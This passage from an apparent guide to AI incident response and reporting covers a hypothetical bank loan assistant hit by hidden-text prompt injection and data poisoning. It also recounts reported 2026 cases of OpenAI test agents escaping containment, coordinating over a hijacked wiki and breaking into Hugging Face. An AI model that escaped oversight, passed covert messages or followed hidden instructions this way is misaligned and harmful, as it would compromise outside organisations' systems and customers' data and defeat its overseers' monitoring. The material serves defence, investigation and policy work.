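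The guide barely mentions AI. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, adapted the six functions to AI systems in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) also proposes extending existing incident response to cover AI. The table applies the six functions to the loan system.

| Function | What the bank does | What AI changes |
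|---|---|---|
| Govern | Decides who may declare an incident and shut systems down | Someone also needs the authority to withdraw a model |
| Identify | Keeps an inventory and a threat model | The inventory includes datasets, weights and prompts |
| Protect | Restricts access and makes backups | A backup of the database alone can't restore the classifier |
| Detect | Looks for unusual activity and declares incidents | The attack may be a sentence in a payslip |
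| Respond | Limits the damage and investigates | The model may behave differently when investigators repeat the input |
| Recover | Restores the system and checks it | The latest backup of a model may already contain the attack |

### What to log

An ordinary server log might record that an applicant uploaded a file at 10:14 and that the assistant queried the database at 10:31, but not whether the file caused the query. To determine that, investigators need the text the model received and the text it produced.

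CoSAI recommends recording the time, the user or machine that acted, the full input and output, the name and version of the model, the documents it retrieved and every tool call. An identifier should link all the steps of one session. Unusual token counts or response times can reveal attacks, such as attempts to copy the model or exhaust its resources. Investigators also need the system prompt and settings. ETSI requires developers to keep an audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts, and recommends logging each change to a system prompt.

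Rerunning the input is a poor substitute for a saved output. If a hidden instruction works one time in five, three reruns will all fail about 51% of the time (0.8³), and investigators who relied on them would miss a working attack.

CoSAI also wants investigators to be able to trace user input into later training data. If the bank discovers a forged payslip in June, its engineers should be able to find out whether the April retraining used it.

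Full logs are expensive to keep, and thieves may want them because they contain every applicant's salary. But if the bank deleted everything after 90 days, it could not reconstruct a poisoning attack that a broker had spread over two years. It could keep the full logs for some months and a smaller record, containing only the broker, trade, label and model version, for several years. Few staff should have access to either.

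### Telling an attack from drift

Drift is a change over time in a model's input data or performance. Suppose the share of scans that a bank's classifier labels "genuine" rises from 90% to 94% in a month. A large employer may have changed its payroll software, or a forger may have found a method that works. CoSAI lists both poisoning and ordinary changes as possible causes of drift, so the bank can't tell from a drift score alone which one occurred.

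1. Engineers run last month's scans through the current classifier and compare the labels with the logged ones. If they differ, the model or the software around it has changed. If they match, the change is probably in the new scans.
2. An analyst breaks the change down by broker, employer, layout and account. New scanners would affect nearly everyone, while an attack is more likely to show up where somebody profits from it.
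3. Staff take 40 payslips from the group that changed most and phone the employers. If 10% of the group were forged, a random sample of 40 would miss every forgery only about 1.5% of the time (0.9^40).

A patient attacker can still make an attack look like drift. If the bank can't tell which it is, it should act as if it were under attack, since sending one employer's payslips to a loan officer for a week causes little disruption. Other signals should prompt an investigation without this analysis, such as a single request for a stranger's record.

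### What to switch off first

The right first step depends on how the system works. CoSAI recommends disabling tools and tightening permissions for an agent, isolating the session and resetting the memory for a system that remembers earlier conversations, and quarantining the suspect source for a system that searches an archive.

The bank should first cut off whatever lets the assistant cause harm beyond the text it writes. An engineer revokes the assistant's database login and stops outgoing letters, which takes minutes and leaves the rest of the system running. If that is not enough, the engineer switches off the archive search and then the whole assistant. The upload page can stay open, with new files going into quarantine. If the attack is on the classifier, the bank would have people classify the scans instead.

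Staff then have to process applications by hand. If each takes 12 minutes, a day's 300 applications need 60 hours of staff time. Four officers working eight hours each could process 160, adding 140 to the backlog every day. Managers would soon want the assistant back, perhaps before the engineers had finished. The plan should therefore state which applications can wait.

Responders sometimes let an attack continue to learn more about it. Nelson and colleagues advise discussing this with the legal department first, and warn that the attacker may use the delay to gain more access. An attacking AI agent can use a delay well because it may try many routes at once and does not need to sleep.

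### Preserving evidence

CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, but if the assistant is sending out customer data, more records may leak during the copying. The bank can usually avoid this conflict by starting with a containment step that deletes nothing, such as revoking the database login, which leaves the logs and the assistant's memory intact. Resetting the memory destroys evidence, so the bank should copy it first.

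For a prompt injection, the analysts need the original payslip file, because a printout would not show white text. They also copy the full input and output, the tool calls and their results, and the settings. If they suspect poisoning, they copy the model weights and training data too. They record who made each copy and when, and calculate its hash so that they can later show that nobody altered it. The language model's supplier may have logs that the bank lacks, and the bank should ask the supplier to preserve those logs before they expire.

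CoSAI suggests using AI to summarise evidence, but warns that attackers can target such tools. The instruction hidden in the payslip is also in the log, and a model that reads the log may follow it, for example by leaving the payslip out of its summary. Analysts should run the model in isolation and without tools, and a person should read the original text of important log entries.

### When a rollback is enough

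What the attacker changed determines whether the bank needs to roll the system back to an earlier version or retrain it to produce a new one.

| What the attacker changed | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the system; a payslip contained instructions | Removes the file and restricts the tool, with no rollback or retraining |
| The archive that the assistant searches | Deletes the planted documents and rebuilds the search index |
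| The system prompt, the settings or a model file | Restores the last version that passes its hash check and tests |
| The training data | Restores a model from before the first bad record, then cleans the data and retrains |
| A bought-in model, before the bank downloaded it | Replaces that model and trains again, because every saved version has the fault |

Suppose the bank discovers the payslips with the blue border only after the third retraining, and has kept just the two previous versions of its classifier. Both already accept many blue-border forgeries, so the bank has no clean version to roll back to. It should keep old versions for longer than an attack is likely to stay hidden, which may be years for slow poisoning.

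The term "known good state" can also be misleading, since all four versions did about equally well on the usual test and would have counted as good. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before using them. For a model, this means running the newly discovered attack on each saved version, starting with the most recent, until one resists it.

Even a clean original would be only a temporary solution, because it would be at least nine months old and would reject genuine payslips with newer layouts. The bank could use it with extra human checks while staff phoned the employers named on the 420 suspect payslips and engineers retrained the classifier on the corrected data.

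The bank also has to save the parts of the system as a set. If engineers restore last month's system prompt but keep this week's filter and query tool, they have a combination nobody has tested. They may not be able to restore the rented language model if the supplier has withdrawn the old version.

### A playbook for prompt injection

A playbook sets out the steps for one kind of incident, so that staff don't have to invent them under pressure. CoSAI has published a sample playbook for prompt injection.

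1. Software scans user inputs, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack wording.
2. If it finds any, it determines which of these sources the wording came from.
3. If a user typed the wording, the software suspends the session and a person reviews it. If it was in a retrieved document, the software filters the content or checks it more strictly. If it was in the agent's configuration, the agent goes offline.
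4. The security team receives an alert with the trace, and the incident goes into a register.

This is a useful outline, but the bank would have to change it. The first step looks for known wording, and Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers easily find new wording. The bank should also start the playbook whenever the assistant makes a forbidden tool call, regardless of the wording in the payslip. The branch for documents ends with a filter, an alert and a log entry. It includes no step for disabling tools or finding out whose data has already leaked, which would be the bank's most urgent tasks.

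The playbook also has to specify who decides. In CoSAI's example, an engineer takes the model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, and the legal department advises. Reaching all of them at two in the morning could take an hour. The bank could let the on-call engineer disable any tool alone but require a senior manager's approval to turn it back on, because delaying some loans unnecessarily is less harmful than possibly exposing every customer's records.

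### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The models were running as agents, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. The timeline is based on the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent use an improvised message board and notices forbidden internet access |
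| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports a network scan; staff on call trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has gained administrator control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
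| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |

Hugging Face detected and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous AI agent system, which the company detected and analysed largely with AI of its own. The company reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but had found no tampering with the public models.

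Preserved evidence helped connect the two investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from an outside account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. It had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had stolen further access tokens, which they used to read 956 secrets, such as keys and credentials, from an OpenAI store. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. They also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that all work with the model family was shut down, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. Nelson and colleagues warn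 that responders underestimate incidents when they check only the systems they already know about.

On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives at other companies were calling on OpenAI to explain what had happened. The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem with contributions from OpenAI (Fortune, 2026).

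The security firm CrowdStrike worked with OpenAI's lawyers on the company's own review and checked key findings. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, assessed the models' behaviour for the review. OpenAI said they would publish their own report. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversaw the review. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided before 19 July still comes mainly from OpenAI, which has an interest in how outsiders judge those decisions.

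### What delayed recognition

OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. The signals reached different people, and each on its own looked like a fault in a test or a problem with one piece of software. A team had seen the message board in May, and responders saw it again in June. Yet in early July, according to the report, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know that the board existed or why the messages between agents mattered.

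The purpose of the tests probably made the signals harder to interpret. A network scan is alarming in a payroll department but looks almost normal during a hacking test. The bank will have the same problem whenever its testers attack the loan system. It can reduce this by listing beforehand which systems each test may touch, so that staff can treat activity on any other system as an incident even if they know a test is under way.

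On 5 July, OpenAI had strong evidence of a compromise and responded quickly to the part it understood. Responders took the service offline, saved its storage and revoked credentials, and engineers rebuilt it with the known weaknesses blocked. But the agents still had tasks they could not solve as intended, and they still tended to look for ways around the restrictions. When the tests resumed two days later, they found another way out. In the terms used in the guide by Nelson and colleagues, OpenAI had repaired the vulnerability without finding the root cause.

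OpenAI's monitoring also had a gap. The company had long monitored some models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but mainly for coding agents its staff used. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. It made that estimate knowing what to look for, so the monitoring might do less well against new behaviour.

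On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which it considered a possible victim. Nobody had yet reported to OpenAI that one of its systems was attacking someone else. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to take any such report seriously, but a company that tests hacking agents could also search its own logs whenever it learns of an attack by an unidentified agent, without waiting for a report.

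### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is extending its incident response plan with a protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by a model that its developers did not intend. The protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate, such as attempts to get past a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also specify which teams must take part and who may pause an activity, isolate a system, inform outsiders or approve a restart.

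The monitoring system is now meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing is now the default, whereas in June responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

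If this rule had applied on 19 July, with staff receiving the alert within 30 minutes and pausing the tests 30 minutes later, the agents would have stopped by about 13:03, well before they read the 956 secrets. The pause would have come too late for Hugging Face, because the break-in there had ended six days earlier. To prevent the break-in, OpenAI would have had to apply the rule in June or keep the tests closed after 5 July.

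In August, OpenAI was still developing parts of the plan: the escalation triggers, the software for halting every test of a given type, and a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answered a page. Automatic stopping is particularly useful because the other measures depend on a person who is awake and willing to interrupt a colleague's experiment.

### A drill for the loan system

CoSAI recommends discussing attack scenarios every quarter and practising technical tasks such as log analysis and containment. The bank can combine the two in a one-day drill, using a copy of the loan system filled with invented customers. (All details are illustrative.)

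In the scenario, a software update on Friday accidentally removed the limit on the assistant's query tool. On Monday morning, an applicant uploads a payslip with a hidden instruction, and the database returns another customer's record. The drill's organisers know all this, but the participants see only the alert.

| Time | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Monitoring software reports that the assistant has read a record outside the open application | The engineer on call treats the alert as real |
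| 9:10 | The assistant loses its database login, and the bank holds all outgoing letters | The engineer on call, without asking anyone |
| 9:30 | The bank declares an incident and starts a written record of every action | The incident lead, from the security department |
| 10:00 | Analysts copy the payslip, the model's input and output, the tool calls and the settings, and ask the supplier to keep its logs | The incident lead decides when engineers may change anything |
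| 11:00 | Officers begin processing urgent applications by hand, and the others wait | The head of lending |
| 12:00 | Analysts search all queries since Friday and find three more stolen records, one of them in a letter that has already gone out | The incident lead widens the investigation |
| 13:00 | Lawyers work out whom the bank has to inform and by when | The head of the legal department |
| 14:00 | Engineers restore the last tested version of the query tool and compare its code with Friday's | The incident lead |
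| 15:00 | Testers upload the original payslip and 50 variants, and the database refuses every request for another customer's record | The lead tester decides whether the repair works |
| 16:00 | The assistant returns for ten applications, with a second officer checking each draft | The head of lending, unless the incident lead objects |
| 17:00 | The night shift receives the written record and a list of signs that would mean switching the assistant off again | The incident lead |

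The organisers should add difficulties. The head of lending could be on a plane, so participants have to find the deputy. One log could lack the model version. The saved copy of the query tool could have the same fault as Friday's, which participants would discover only by testing the copy before restoring it.

They then measure how long the assistant kept its database access after the alert, and how many of the planted thefts the analysts found. Within two weeks, the participants meet to agree on changes, each with an owner and a deadline. If the assistant was back in service by 16:00 but nobody had traced the letter that went out, the bank should count the drill as a failure and run it again.

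## Reporting incidents and vulnerabilities to authorities and others

At 13:00 in the bank's drill, lawyers start working out whom the bank must inform and by when. They have to check several laws, which cover different organisations and define reportable events differently, so a single attack may require three reports or none.

### Who has to report

The AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as the bank. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models, and may cover the bank's language-model supplier. Providers of these models must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

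Both duties depend on the same definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

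Two other EU laws deal with cybersecurity in general. The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of hardware and software products, and the NIS2 Directive covers organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires companies to report that their agents have broken out of a test. The main reporting duties therefore come from the states.

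| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | With the high-risk rules, in December 2027 for credit scoring |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
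| Code of Practice | Providers that signed it | Serious incident, by type | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; otherwise 2, 10 or 15 days, as under Article 73 | EU AI Office | Voluntary |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | Vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or severe incident affecting a product's security | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 | National incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 11 September 2026 |
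| NIS2 | Essential and important organisations | Significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 | National incident response team or authority | October 2024, through national laws |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an authority such as the police | January 2026 |
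| New York, RAISE Act | Large developer of frontier models | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | New York State, through a new office in its financial regulator | January 2027 |

Illinois will also introduce a 72-hour deadline at the start of 2027, with essentially the same definition.

A short deadline helps less than it seems to, because the time usually runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident. A company that monitors its agents poorly therefore gets more time to report. OpenAI found the connection between its agents and the break-in at Hugging Face on 20 July 2026. Under the Code's five-day deadline, it would have had until 25 July to report, nine days after Hugging Face itself disclosed the attack.

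The AI Act expressly allows a provider of a high-risk system to send an incomplete initial report and follow it with a complete one (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or thinks one reasonably likely, so it cannot wait until its investigation is over.

### Was the Hugging Face incident reportable?

OpenAI notified EU authorities that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. California officials said the incident fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

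SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or bodily injury, one after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights and the other after a developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. No such harm occurred at Hugging Face.

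The fourth comes closer. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, and they did get past its controls. But exploiting a software flaw is not necessarily deception, and how much the break-in revealed about catastrophic risk is debatable, so the officials' reading is defensible. On that reading, New York's shorter deadline would not have produced a report either, because the definition there is essentially the same.

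The European answer is less clear. Nobody died, and Hugging Face was able to rebuild its compromised systems. The repairs cost money, but perhaps not enough to count as serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta conclude that the definition of a serious incident arguably would not cover the attack. They also note that the European Commission's non-binding guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents.

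In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue instead that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

Such luck can easily affect what must be reported under the Act, because the definition depends on an incident's consequences, even though the agents' behaviour may be the more important warning. If the same agents had used the same methods to enter a server that held only public data, and the owner had restored it in an hour, OpenAI would still have lost control of its agents, but there would have been no serious harm to report. If the server had held medical records, the intrusion could have infringed people's fundamental rights. The agents were looking for the answers to a test and probably did not choose their target by what else was stored there.

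Whether the duty applies may also depend on which model was involved. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reads Article 55 as applying only once a model is on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it had never released. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. A regulator can more easily argue that the duty applies if a released model took part. Under The Next Web's reading, an incident involving only unreleased models could fall outside the duty.

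The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes a closed test and affects real systems. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports the Commission's position that providers' duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market.

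The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the law better. If an escaped model breaks into a company's systems, the damage is the same whether or not the developer had started selling the model. But a court would have to reconcile that reading with the exemption, and no court has yet done so.

### Two other OpenAI incidents

Because the threshold is so uncertain, developers have considerable freedom to decide what to report. In one case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web found no theft or demonstrated harm, yet OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, concludes that the event does not obviously meet the legal test. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders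 cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

In May 2026, OpenAI models had also escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed OpenAI had sent no formal report on this incident. It adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report. According to Soares, the Act required one. OpenAI did report another incident, which had no known damage.

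Outside researchers discovered the wiki takeover. The Next Web points out that a reporting system has an obvious weakness if it depends on the provider noticing an incident first. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter which objects that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

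OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked further questions about how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. A regulator with a working reporting system would already have had the first two pieces of information.

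### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, wants lawmakers in the EU and the US states to change their reporting rules in seven ways. The second column applies each recommendation to the Hugging Face incident.

| Recommendation | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | OpenAI might have had to report the forbidden internet access it noticed in May, six weeks before the break-in |
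| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The unreleased model would clearly have been covered |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Investigators would not have depended on OpenAI's consent |
| Require more reliable ways to identify whose agent is acting | Hugging Face might have learned sooner who was attacking it |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Investigators could have relied on a known set of logs |
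| Encourage early, candid reports with trial safe harbours | OpenAI could have shared its first suspicions at less legal risk |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Other developers could have checked their own test environments for the same weakness |

Each of the first two recommendations would leave a gap without the other. A near-miss rule that covered only released models would have left out much of what happened in OpenAI's tests, and a rule for internal use that still required serious harm would not have covered the warning in May.

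Identifying agents will probably be the hardest to achieve. A developer could label its agents' internet traffic, but OpenAI's agents took over another company's public code sandbox and ran most of the attack from there, so a label on OpenAI's own connections might not have reached Hugging Face. Developers would also need to keep logs they can search when a victim asks.

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from specified legal consequences if they meet its conditions. GovAI proposes only to pilot safe harbours, which is sensible because a badly designed one could protect a company from the consequences of its negligence.

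### Where to draw the line for near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Hennis notes that the term appears three times in the Code of Practice but not in the AI Act. Under the Code, near misses can lead a provider to reassess its whole safety framework or update its report on a model. They also help the provider identify new risks. The provider keeps this information for its own use unless the event is also a serious incident. NIS2 lets organisations report near misses voluntarily.

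The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, argues that voluntary channels are generally better for lower-risk incidents and early signs of trouble, and that not every anomaly or near miss should require a formal report. That position is reasonable for a blocked query, but less so for a model that has left its test environment. According to GovAI, the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, companies that AI agents had broken into, government evaluators and the developers' own disclosures. Fischer and Presta report that Google took almost two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

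A rule could require a report whenever an agent enters a system that its operator had not authorised it to enter, whatever it does there. Companies could check this fairly quickly from their logs, without estimating how much harm the agent might have done. If the database refused the assistant's request, the bank would only record the refusal in its internal log. If the database returned a stranger's record, the bank would report it, even if the assistant never used the record in a letter.

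Georgetown University's research centre CSET proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reporting with a channel open to the public, which would have suited the people who found the wiki. It also proposes an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

### Objections to wider reporting

Regulators could receive more reports than they can read. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites a count of tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behaviour at frontier developers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began. For illustration, if 20,000 near misses arrived in a year and each took an hour to assess, the work would occupy about 12 full-time staff, a third of the unit. Developers could instead send individual reports only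 when an agent crosses a boundary, and quarterly totals for the rest. The totals would still show a sudden rise.

Legal exposure is the harder problem. On 3 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role, 15 US state attorneys general asked it to preserve its records. Dempsey reports that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 20 August and California's on 30 September. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that each extra detail in a report will help someone sue.

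The Code of Practice says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis thinks this removes an incentive for companies to argue that ambiguous events fall below the reporting threshold. This protection helps less if a plaintiff can still use the facts in the report. But a company that breaks the reporting rules by staying silent risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*.

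IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. American aviation already has a safe harbour of this kind. Pilots report near misses to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A version for AI could bar the use of a report in imposing fines or in lawsuits, while leaving the company liable for harm proved from other evidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies of reporting schemes in safety-critical industries, and considers how schemes differ when the agency that receives the reports is also the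 regulator.

Reports can also help attackers. Hugging Face's attack logs contained live attack commands and stolen credentials, and the agents had used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. OpenAI told that company about the flaw but did not name it in public. Developers can avoid most of this risk by reporting confidentially to the authority and publishing a version after the repair. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law. However, the authority's files would then describe unrepaired weaknesses at every major developer, making it an attractive target.

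### How governments have responded

An OpenAI agent also breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month before telling the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* that Australia backed 18 recommendations on AI safety in November 2026, after the incident.

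A company could meet a 72-hour reporting deadline with an email that nobody reads until the following week. Governments could avoid this by publishing one address for urgent reports and staffing it at night.

Two US representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face incident. The bill would require reports of events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million of damage or a model hiding its actions from monitoring. However, it covers these events only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not have required a report on the Hugging Face incident. The draft dates from 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the break-in. The FRONTIER bill would introduce incident reporting and independent audits and override state law in three areas, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If the federal reporting threshold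 were as high as California's, developers would deal with fewer authorities but would not have to report more incidents.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

An incident report describes something that has happened, while a vulnerability report describes a weakness that someone could exploit and often comes from an outsider. Specialists have an established procedure for handling vulnerabilities in ordinary software, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

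1. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the manufacturer, or to a coordinator such as a national incident response team.
2. The manufacturer reproduces the flaw and agrees on a publication date with the researcher, often about 90 days away.
3. The manufacturer writes a patch, and users install it.
4. The researcher publishes the details, usually with a standard identifier that lets others check whether their version is affected.

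Waiting 90 days to publish a vulnerability protects users because it gives the manufacturer time to repair the product. A prompt injection may have no patch, because blocking one wording leaves others that work. Publishing it after 90 days would then help attackers who can adapt the wording, but other banks would remain unaware of the weakness if it were kept secret.

Models also share flaws. Zou and colleagues found that attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, so a researcher who finds one may have to warn several competing developers at once. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, and details of its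 use are unclear. A small bank or an independent researcher would not benefit from it directly.

It may not be obvious who should receive the report. If a hidden line in a payslip gets a bank's AI assistant to fetch a stranger's salary, the model's supplier can make the model more resistant, but only the bank can restrict the assistant's query tool. The report should go to both and include the exact model version and how many repeated attempts succeeded.

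The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include weaknesses in a model that is part of a product. A manufacturer has to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting one. Applied literally, this could require a warning about every new wording of an attack that worked on a customer's assistant. It would be more useful to treat variants as one vulnerability and report again only when an attack gives access to something new.

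### Protecting good-faith researchers

Researchers who look for flaws may break a supplier's terms of use, which often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards. They could lose their accounts or be sued. Fischer and Presta explain that American computer crime law requires prosecutors to prove intentional access to a computer without authorisation, which is difficult when an agent acted by itself. A researcher who deliberately tests someone else's system may therefore be easier to prosecute than a company whose agent broke into one. The Justice Department tells its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

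*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three changes. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow common rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and promise legal protection to researchers who follow the rules. A shared coordination system would pass each report to everyone it affects, so researchers would not have to find the right recipient themselves.

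A safe harbour for researchers needs limits, because a thief could claim to have been doing research. The bank could promise not to sue anyone who uses a test copy filled with invented customers, stops after demonstrating a flaw, keeps no real data and reports the flaw within a few days. ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, so the bank needs one anyway. The policy should say where to send reports and how soon the bank will reply.

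### What the bank would owe

In the drill, the assistant had read four customers' records by noon, and one customer's salary had gone out in a letter to a stranger. Two more EU laws are relevant here, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the computer systems of banks and other financial companies. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting Deployer Guide* notes that a report under the AI Act does not replace one under the GDPR.

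The table counts from the first alert at 9:00 on Monday, which is the cautious choice.

| Recipient | Does the bank owe a report? | Latest time |
|---|---|---|
| Financial supervisor, under DORA | Probably | Four hours after the bank classifies the incident as major, and no later than 9:00 on Tuesday |
| Data protection authority, under the GDPR | Yes, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 9:00 on Thursday |
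| The affected customers, under the GDPR | If the risk to them is high | Without undue delay |
| Financial supervisor, under Article 73 of the AI Act | Probably not, and not before the high-risk rules apply | 15 days, if the incident were serious |
| Authorities under NIS2 | No, because DORA replaces this duty for banks | – |
| Authorities under the Cyber Resilience Act | Probably not, because the bank built the system for its own use | – |
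| The language model's supplier | Only if the contract says so | As the contract says |

DORA comes first because it has the shortest deadline. Malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to data loss can be enough to make an incident major if it affects a critical service, even if only four records are involved. The bank should therefore classify the incident that afternoon. If it decides at 13:00 that the incident is major, the first notification is due at 17:00, when the night shift takes over, so the drill's plan should name someone to send it.

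The GDPR report can follow when the analysts know more, but the bank should tell the customer whose salary details were leaked to a stranger as soon as it has confirmed the leak. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so the lawyers should check which version applies. The bank should also warn its supplier, even if the contract doesn't require it, because the same hidden instruction may work at other banks.

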